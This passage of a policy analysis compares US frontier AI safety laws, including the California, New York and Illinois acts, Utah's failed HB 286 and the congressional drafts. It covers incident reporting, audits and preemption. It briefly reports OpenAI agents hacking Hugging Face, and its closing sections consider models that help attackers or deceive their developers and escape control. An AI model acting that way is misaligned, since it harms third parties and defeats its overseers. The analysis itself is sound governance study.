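| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
| Size of catastrophe | At least 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model | Not covered | Covered |

Most of these changes weakened the law. The largest removed the ban on releasing high-risk models, so a developer that finds its model dangerous can still release it unless its own safety framework prohibits that.

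But two of the changes made the law stricter. New York lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe. It also copied California's rule on misalignment, which its own bill had lacked, by adding loss of control to the risks that developers must manage.

CSIS thinks legislators included distilled models in the earlier bill because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. It suggests they later dropped the clause because it would not have covered small, powerful models made by other techniques. That would be a reason to widen the clause rather than delete it, since distilled models may now be left uncovered too.

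New York also kept some rules of its own. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with the state every two years, and the law creates an oversight office.

### Illinois combines the two laws

Illinois legislators had several other frontier bills to choose from in 2026:

- HB 4799, summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), used the same title as SB 53 and proposed "ILCompute", a public computing cloud like the one in California's bill.
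- SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.
- HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have made both frontier developers and large chatbot providers publish a plan for public safety and child protection.

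The bill that became law was SB 315. Its frontier definitions are in an amendment filed on May 19 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill's author was Mary Edly-Allen, the senator who had said that government got social media wrong and must not get AI wrong. That remark explains why she wanted to act on AI, but SB 315 contains no removal duty, age check, warning label or other tool from social media law.

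Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table draws on the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Source of Illinois's rule |
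|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Copied |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Copied |
| Safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Copied, with a later start |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | New York |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | New York, but more frequent |
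| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes | California |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | New |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | New York |
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | New oversight office | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general | Similar to California |

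Illinois's enacted text sets the reporting deadline at 72 hours, although CSIS gives it as 15 days. All three states also require developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours.

The evidence of copying is much stronger for these laws than for most AI laws. Illinois defines catastrophic risk in California's words, including "expert-level assistance" with weapons and conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the states' definitions virtually identical. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also says the law is "modeled after similar laws in California and New York".

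Illinois also copied the weaknesses of California's definitions. Its 72-hour deadline applies to the same narrow set of events as California's 15-day deadline. OpenAI could have told California that no report was due when its agents hacked Hugging Face, and it could tell Illinois the same if they did so again in 2027. Pritzker signed the law in the month of the hack, too early for legislators to learn from it.

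The computing threshold of 10^26 operations that three states now share has a similar problem, because most leading models may not reach it. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models were above the threshold and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it. The European Union applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10^25.

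### What the Illinois audits check

From January 2028 every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability before staff use it widely. The auditor can ask for the test records and, if a model has none, must describe the failure in the audit report. The attorney general could then seek a penalty. If the developer promises only to consider such tests where appropriate, the auditor may find nothing wrong.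 The audit makes a company's promises easier to enforce, but it does not set a minimum standard of safety.

The text does not require an audit of compliance with the whole act, although law firms' summaries describe it that way, because the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor might still examine incident reporting indirectly, since the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

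The public will see a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report. The state will also receive a redacted copy, and the act gives officials no clear right to demand the full version. The auditor may see the unredacted material, but the developer can require that it be read on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Officials will therefore depend heavily on the auditor's judgment.

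Good auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. CSIS worries that penalties for auditors could discourage independent researchers from entering the field, but the enacted Illinois law applies its penalties to developers.

Illinois's audit clause is new as law, but some of its wording comes from SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. The clause requires auditors to assess a developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", a phrase from SB 1047 that also appears in Adam's Law, California's second chatbot law. The Illinois version makes these people "responsible for such implementation", although nothing earlier in the sentence specifies what they are implementing. This appears to be another trace of an older text. The phrase may have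 reached Illinois through another bill.

### Partial and unfinished copies

Massachusetts's S. 2630, which reproduces California's text, had not passed when CSIS finished its study. Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from California's model. Connecticut and Virginia have also enacted a different approach based on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check AI systems.

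Michigan's HB 4668 departs further from California's model. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents, so it lacks the mandatory incident reporting that is one of the most useful parts of SB 53. CSIS described the bill as far from final approval.

Michigan's test for which models to cover may be better than California's, however. It would cover any model that cost more than $5 million in computing, if the developer had spent at least $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on ten models, none of which reaches 10^26 operations. California's duties would apply to none of them, but Michigan's would apply to every model that cost more than $5 million.

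This approach would probably cover many of the Claude models that Kaplan said fall below 10^26. It would also cover some harmless models, and as computing gets cheaper, a rival could make a dangerous model for less than $5 million. But the bill would still solve much of SB 53's problem with smaller models.

### Who carried the model between states

Frontier AI rules spread through a small group of people. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, and that many of the same civil society groups worked on the state bills and on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some of these groups shared philanthropic funders. Some experts were also involved in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote Newsom's expert report and was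 vice-chair of another EU working group.

AI companies also made policy proposals. While states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators. It covered only the largest developers and centered on disclosure, as SB 53 does. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on June 2, 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

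Uniform rules make compliance easier for developers. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only modest changes to comply with Illinois's until its audits begin. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. The Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with European data protection law. If they do, Illinois's audits will affect companies' behavior well beyond the state.

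### Learning, emulation or industry influence?

CSIS found that the strictest proposals failed, while moderate ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators dropped the power to shut a model down, and New York dropped its ban on high-risk releases. California's legislature added mandatory outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before passing the bill. CSIS suggests there was a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards SB 53 once it had set a benchmark.

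New York and Illinois could not have judged California's model by SB 53's results. Hochul signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois acted only six months after it did. California will not publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. Legislators could learn from California which bill a governor would sign, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and then approved SB 53. That is useful politically, but it is not evidence of whether the law makes AI safer.

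Emulation best explains the shared wording. It also fits the copied flaws, which a state learning from experience would have had reason to fix. The president's December 2025 executive order against burdensome state AI laws pressured states, but Illinois added duties after the order, so coercion is a poor explanation for its law.

Industry influence better explains which duties were dropped. Companies opposed mandatory outside evaluations, and the duties that survived were mostly ones leading developers had already promised to carry out. This influence can work through other mechanisms of diffusion rather than as a separate one. It can work through competition, if legislators fear companies will leave, or through emulation, if they copy a peer's law because companies there have already accepted it.

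The pattern that CSIS describes is also based on only six state bills, and their drafters influenced one another, so the bills are not independent tests of what can pass. Illinois fits the pattern poorly because its audits survived after California and New York had both dropped theirs. The leading developers are concentrated in California, so Illinois may have had less to lose by annoying them. Governor Pritzker also had a reason to go beyond the other states. In JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), he calls Illinois a "national leader" in setting guardrails, a claim that would have been harder to make if the state had simply copied their laws.

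### The House proposals

The states' model reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its first title deals with frontier models, and the draft also covers subjects such as AI literacy and workforce training.

The draft would require developers to report to the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on how they reduce risks and on safety incidents. CAISI would license independent verification organizations to audit developers. The draft combines the approach of California, New York and Illinois with the kind of verification that Virginia and Connecticut had adopted.

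The GW Regulatory Studies Center compares the House draft to the Consumer Product Safety Act, because the draft defines a product, requires checks against safety rules and makes companies report accidents. That comparison fits better than one with social media law. It also shows how much frontier rules have changed since 2023, when safety frameworks were voluntary.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), developers' duties would vary with their size and include risk-management frameworks, incident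 reports and independent audits.

The FRONTIER Act would cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development. This is closer to Michigan's approach than to California's, and it could cover a developer whose best models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Its effectiveness would depend on whether the duties applied to all of that developer's capable models or only to its largest.

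### The Senate draft

A draft under negotiation in the Senate would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on the draft. The negotiators were two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text.

Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

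| | Great American AI Act (House draft) | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps from the state laws | Disclosure and incident reports | Risk frameworks, incident reports and Illinois-style audits | A focus on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models |
| Adds | Auditors licensed by a federal body | Coverage based on research spending | A duty of care and a power to block releases |
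| Effect on state laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Sets uniform standards to avoid a patchwork | Overrides state AI laws |

The Senate draft revives the kind of power that state legislators had given up. New York removed its ban on high-risk releases, and Newsom vetoed the ban in SB 1047. If Congress enacted such a rule, that would be strong evidence against the idea that only mild frontier laws can pass.

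Recent events may explain the change better than the states' actions do. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws, because it considered a general release too dangerous. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced the company to do this, and that another company might have released the model. The White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release, but its June executive order set up only a voluntary process. The Hugging Face hack followed in July, after CSIS had finished its analysis.

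### What Congress would override

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that the House draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House has argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This argument is stronger for frontier models than for deepfakes or chatbots, because a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. But for the same reason, one state's audits can benefit people in every other state while Congress has no law of its own.

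The legal scholar Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the House draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it preempts state law so broadly. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept preemption only alongside strong federal rules, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk.

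Illinois's SB 315 lets developers comply by following a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires independent audits about as strict as those in SB 315. A developer could not avoid an audit by following a weak federal disclosure rule. This clause would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress preempted SB 315 altogether.

The timing of federal preemption would affect what anyone could learn from the state laws. If a three-year preemption ran from early 2027 to early 2030 and covered SB 315, Illinois's audits could not start in 2028 as planned. Federal audits might provide similar evidence, but nobody could compare their results with those from a state that took a different approach.

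None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying child safety legislation should come first. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

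## Utah's HB 286: child safety and frontier safety in one bill

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked for Google, introduced Utah's HB 286. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish one plan for preventing catastrophes and another for protecting children. A House committee approved it unanimously, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died without a final vote.

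### What the bill required

HB 286's main duties applied to developers that had trained a model using at least 10^26 operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. The table uses the version the committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

| Part of the bill | What it required | Closest precedent |
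|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | California's safety framework, with the same ten subjects |
| Child protection plan | Publish and follow a plan for any chatbot that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users | None in the California or New York frontier laws |
| Risk summaries | Publish summaries of risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified model | California, extended to child safety |
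| Incident reports | Tell the state within 15 days, or the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's deadlines, with more events covered |
| Internal-use summaries | Report every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | California, which lets developers set another schedule themselves |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against employees who report dangers or violations | California, with more employees covered |
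| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | New York |

HB 286 would have fixed some weaknesses in California's SB 53. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. They would also have had to report losing control of a model if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, whereas California requires a report of lost control only if it causes death or injury. The bill was due to take effect on May 6, 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not make a catastrophe more likely, but it could not have avoided reporting just because nobody was injured.

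The bill's whistleblower protections were also broader than California's, which cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Utah's bill would have protected any employee, including a billing engineer who noticed altered security logs, and would have let a court award double back pay to someone the company had fired.

### A frontier law extended to children

The bill's backers presented it as a continuation of Utah's work on social media. Fiefia's announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, published by Utah Policy, says that HB 286 "builds on that leadership". In it, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode says that social media taught people that "we can't trust tech companies to voluntarily choose to protect our families". Fiefia's earlier Digital Choice Act, from 2025, requires social media services to let users move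 their data and connections to a rival service.

The bill's text has little in common with social media law. It doesn't require age checks, content removal or warning labels, and it doesn't limit feeds. The seven subjects that the child protection plan must cover, including risk assessment, outside evaluators and incident response, closely follow subjects in the public safety plan. HB 286 therefore extends a tool designed for frontier risk to child protection, rather than applying social media rules to frontier models.

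This approach would have left a large gap in child protection. A company that ran a companion chatbot but had never trained a frontier model would have had no duties under HB 286, however many children used its product.

Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee considered similar bills in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. The bills shared a template. An Illinois General Assembly bill defines "child safety risk" in almost the same words as Utah's, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) does the same with its definition of "catastrophic risk". The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of California's SB 53, helped shape the Utah bill, according to TechBuzz News (2026). Andrew Doris, an analyst there, testified for Nebraska's bill and briefed a Tennessee advisory council on that state's version.

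### How the bill died

Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not interfere with how companies develop AI, and would only require them to explain how they would keep children and the public safe and to report any incidents (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent.

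On the House floor, Fiefia argued for the bill by citing the death of a teenager named Adam, who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He accused the company behind the chatbot of ignoring its own safety protocols to beat a competitor to market. Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside without a vote.

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, declares categorical opposition to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no reasons and proposes no changes.

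Accounts disagree about whether the memo came before the House set the bill aside. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days earlier, but the dated history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House circled the bill on February 5, a week before the memo. The memo can't have caused that decision, though earlier pressure might have. Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the memo, says White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward.

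The memo may still have kept the bill from returning. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). The House struck the bill's enacting clause on March 6, the last day of the session. HB 286 never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the Senate.

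Utah's leaders also had their own doubts. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security. Eight months before he received the memo, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore had distinguished Utah's AI laws from "foundational regulations" that restrict what companies can develop, according to Deseret News (2025). Fiefia insisted that HB 286 was not that kind of law, but a legislator who disagreed had a reason to oppose it without prompting from Washington.

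### The chatbot bill that also failed

Fiefia had a second bill that session, HB 438, on companion chatbots. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human, barred chatbots from promoting suicide or sexual behavior to them, and made operators offer crisis resources. Its last version, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would also have required state rules on checking users' ages. Unlike HB 286, the bill resembled the chatbot laws other states were passing.

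Schultz said the House would "for sure" move ahead with HB 438 while it kept studying HB 286. The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on February 20. The bill failed in the Senate on March 5 by 12 votes to 15 (roll calls in PRIA 2026), even though Cullimore was its Senate sponsor. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that it fell three votes short.

Schultz's remark fits the claim that federal pressure steers states away from frontier rules and towards child safety, but the Senate vote doesn't, because Utah ended the session with neither law. The governor did sign a narrower bill on harmful content, HB 276, on March 24 (LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026)). It deals with intimate deepfakes, and its sponsor, Ariel Defay, told a committee that large platforms would need the consent of the person depicted.

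### The executive order and its exception for child safety

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several ways to act against state AI laws:

- Section 3 creates a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court.
- Section 4 tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
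- Section 5 makes states with laws on that list ineligible for some broadband money. It also tells agencies to consider denying other grants to states that pass such laws, unless they agree not to enforce them.
- Section 8 orders a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws.

Section 8 of the order says the proposal to Congress must not preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, among other subjects. This exception does not limit the lawsuits, the list or the funding conditions. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* pointed this out to supporters who thought the order did not affect child safety laws.

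Many people had understood the exception more broadly. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accuses the White House of breaking an assurance by David Sacks, its AI adviser, that it would not use the new powers against child safety laws. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), a White House official says the administration never told a state that it could not protect children. They could both be right if the administration objected only to the frontier half of HB 286. But then it could have asked Fiefia to remove that half, and Axios's source said the White House had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

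The same dispute arose over Tennessee's combined bill. Doris argued that the bill qualified for the exception because it concerned child safety and transparency and did not tell companies how to build models. NetChoice (2026), the trade association that challenges many social media laws, told legislators that the frontier duties fell "well outside any child safety exception". NetChoice has the better argument on this point, because a plan to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon is not a child safety rule, even if the same bill also covers chatbots.

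### Did federal pressure steer the states?

The White House was trying to stop a policy from spreading, whereas coercion often pushes states to adopt one. It had little formal power over HB 286, since the task force and the Commerce Department's list cover only enacted laws. Its influence probably came from the threat of later penalties and from Republican legislators' reluctance to oppose a Republican president.

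The best evidence of steering comes from Tennessee. Senator Ken Yager, the Republican sponsor of the state's combined bill, told a committee on April 7 that he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer, and now covered "only chatbots." According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an April report on both states, White House officials also contacted Nebraska legislators, and a similar amendment narrowed that state's bill to chatbots.

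Yager may have overstated how much of the Tennessee bill had been cut. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* describes a version that still covered catastrophic risk but defined it more narrowly.

The narrowed bills also failed. Tennessee's passed the House 94 to 0 on April 16 but never passed the Senate. Nebraska's legislature shelved its bill the next day (LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026)). Both states enacted separate chatbot laws instead. Nebraska's passed with 49 votes as part of a package that also covered farm data (FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026)).

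Public concern could have produced much of this pattern without any federal pressure. New York and California passed their first chatbot laws before the executive order. In early February 2026, a week before the Utah memo, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) linked legislators' interest in chatbots to lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Oregon and Washington, whose Democratic leaders had little reason to please the president, also passed chatbot laws that year but no frontier laws.

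Comparing the parties is more informative. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states passed chatbot laws, but the three main frontier laws all came from Democratic-led states (California, New York and Illinois). This could be because White House pressure worked mainly on Republicans, or because Republican legislatures were already less willing to regulate developers. None of those legislatures had passed a frontier law before the order either.

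The formal threats seem to have mattered less. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money under the order. It also reports that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Asked about the president's threat, Mary Edly-Allen, who wrote Illinois's frontier law, described her state as "pretty independent."

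Federal pressure therefore probably changed the outcome of particular frontier proposals in Republican states. It is a much weaker explanation for why states took up chatbot regulation.

### Does child safety help or hurt frontier rules?

Supporters of combined bills can argue that including child safety wins votes for frontier duties that would otherwise seem remote. At a hearing on Nebraska's bill, the speakers in favor included the Secure AI Project, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the state's Catholic conference and someone from the attorney general's office, according to the Nebraska Legislature. Few of these groups would be likely to speak for a bill about stolen model weights. In Utah, bereaved parents wrote to the state's leaders asking them to revive HB 286.

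The votes are harder to interpret. Utah's 8–0 committee vote came before the White House's opposition was public and covered both halves of the bill, so it doesn't show how many members cared about catastrophic risk. Tennessee's 94–0 vote came after amendments had weakened the frontier half. HB 286's backers also cited a survey in which 90% of Utah voters supported making developers adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", but voters who cared only about children would have said yes too. Illinois passed its frontier law almost unanimously without a child protection plan, so frontier rules don't always need child safety measures to pass.

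The opposing argument is that child safety draws attention away from frontier risk. Fiefia's floor speech about Adam was a powerful case for the child protection plan, but it gave legislators little reason to keep the plan for frontier risk. A combined bill also makes compromise easy, since its sponsor can drop the frontier duties and still pass a law to protect children. The amendments in Tennessee and Nebraska dropped those duties, although neither bill became law.

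Enforcement could suffer similarly. Under HB 286, one small state office would have received reports of both kinds of incident. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026) estimates the bill's continuing net cost at $105,000 a year, roughly enough for one employee. Harm to children would probably generate most of the reports, because parents can see it and complain, while staff might not read the quarterly summaries of internal use. However, the bill would have put penalties from child safety cases into an enforcement account that could pay for experts on frontier models. Nobody can say which effect would have been larger, because no state has enforced such a law.

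HB 286 is weak evidence for either argument. It never got a final vote, the memo did not say which half was unfixable, and Utah had no separate frontier bill for comparison. HB 438, a child safety bill with no frontier duties, also failed in the same legislature. A better test would be for several similar states to vote on separate and combined bills in the same year.

Fiefia may get another chance to pass HB 286. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so defying the White House evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him. In September Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called for a national framework that includes whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). But the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would bar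 states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, while preserving rules that protect minors. If it passed in that form, Utah could probably still enact the bill's child protection provisions, but not its frontier provisions.

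## What each law would do about dangerous capabilities and misalignment

State laws on deepfakes and chatbots would do almost nothing about a model that helps an attacker (situation B) or one that deceives its own developer (situation C). The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have some effect on both, but their provisions deal more with planning for a disaster than with detecting one early. The table applies the five questions and the three situations to each group of laws.

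| | Election deepfake laws | Intimate deepfake laws | Companion chatbot laws | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Utah's HB 286 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | People who make or spread fakes | People who share fakes; platforms; in Minnesota, owners of nudify tools (on hold) | Companies that run chatbots | Developers of the largest models | The largest developers |
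| What triggers the duty? | A deceptive fake or an AI-made advertisement | Sharing or threatening to share; a victim's notice | Conversations with users, especially minors | A large training run, then releases and listed incidents | The same, plus chatbots that minors use |
| When does it apply? | From publication, often only near an election | From sharing, or from use of a nudify tool | From public use; before release under Adam's Law | From training, though some duties wait for release | The same |
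| What does the state learn? | What complaints and lawsuits reveal | What complaints and lawsuits reveal | In California, yearly figures and audit summaries | Incident reports and, at least in California and Illinois, summaries of risk from internal use | The same, with more incidents covered |
| What can the state do? | Seek penalties or court orders | Prosecute, seek penalties, require removal | Seek penalties; in New York, possibly shut a chatbot down | Seek penalties, but not block a release | Seek penalties, but not block a release |
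| A: harmful output reaches a person | Covers fakes of candidates | Covers sexual fakes | Covers self-harm and harm to minors | Not covered, short of a catastrophe | Covers harm to minors |
| B: a model helps an attacker | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if the user is an adult | A plan beforehand; a report only after grave harm | Much the same |
| C: a model deceives its developer in-house | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | A report if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Also a report of lost control that shows such a risk |

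### How close are situations B and C?

The length of software task that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

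If that trend held until January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin, the horizon would be 27 × 2^(13.4/3.6), or roughly 350 hours, which is about nine working weeks. The trend may not hold. A long time horizon is not dangerous in itself, but serious cyberattacks and sustained efforts to evade monitoring both require long chains of technical steps.

The evidence on hacking is more direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. Defenders can fix those flaws, but an attacker with the same model could exploit them. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger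 security controls. The company chose to do this, and no state frontier law gives officials the power to order such a pause.

The evidence on misalignment is more reassuring for now. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If capabilities keep growing at the rate METR has reported, limited capability will stop being a good reason to think the risk is low before most of the state laws have produced much evidence.

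More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for AI development to slow down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over AI's safety risks. If companies responded by keeping their strongest models internal, situation C would matter more, and duties that begin at public release would apply to fewer models. OpenAI's research found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, Boone reports.

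### Situation B, step by step

Suppose two adults use the same frontier model. One wants to grow a dangerous pathogen and the other wants to break into a hospital's network.

| What happens | Who knows | Duty under the frontier laws | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests the model and releases it | The developer and any outside testers | Follow the safety framework; publish a transparency report | Seek a penalty for a broken framework or false statement |
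| The model helps both users | The users, and perhaps the developer from its logs | None | Nothing, because it doesn't know |
| The developer notices and closes their accounts | The developer and the users | Apparently none | Investigate, if the developer calls the police |
| The attacks succeed anyway | The victims; the developer, if someone traces the help to its model | A report if the pathogen causes a catastrophe; probably none for the hospital | Prosecute the attackers; seek a penalty if the developer broke its framework |

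As written, these laws do not require a developer that discovers a bioweapon plot in its chat logs to tell anyone. The 24-hour warning rule covers only critical safety incidents, and misuse counts as one only when a catastrophic risk has materialized and done harm, so a user's plan does not qualify.

Most companies would surely call the police in a case this extreme, but they may not in less clear cases. OpenAI, for example, did not alert Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A legislature could require developers to report credible plans for mass harm, but this would reduce privacy because companies would have a reason to read more of their customers' conversations. Nervous companies would also report innocent users, such as novelists and microbiology students.

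The last row depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous the model is. If the pathogen makes 30 people ill, the harm may be too small to count as a catastrophe. If the hospital attack kills patients, the developer may still not have to report it, because the hacker was directing the model.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if only incidents causing enormous damage must be reported, officials would learn little new from the reports. This is true of the attack itself, but a report could still reveal which model the attacker used and how.

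The frontier laws are therefore most useful in situation B before the release. A large developer has to explain how it decides whether its model could help with a biological weapon, and a developer that promises a test has to run it. This is an improvement on the content laws, which require nothing similar, but its value depends on the quality of the tests, which the developer chooses.

### Situation C, step by step

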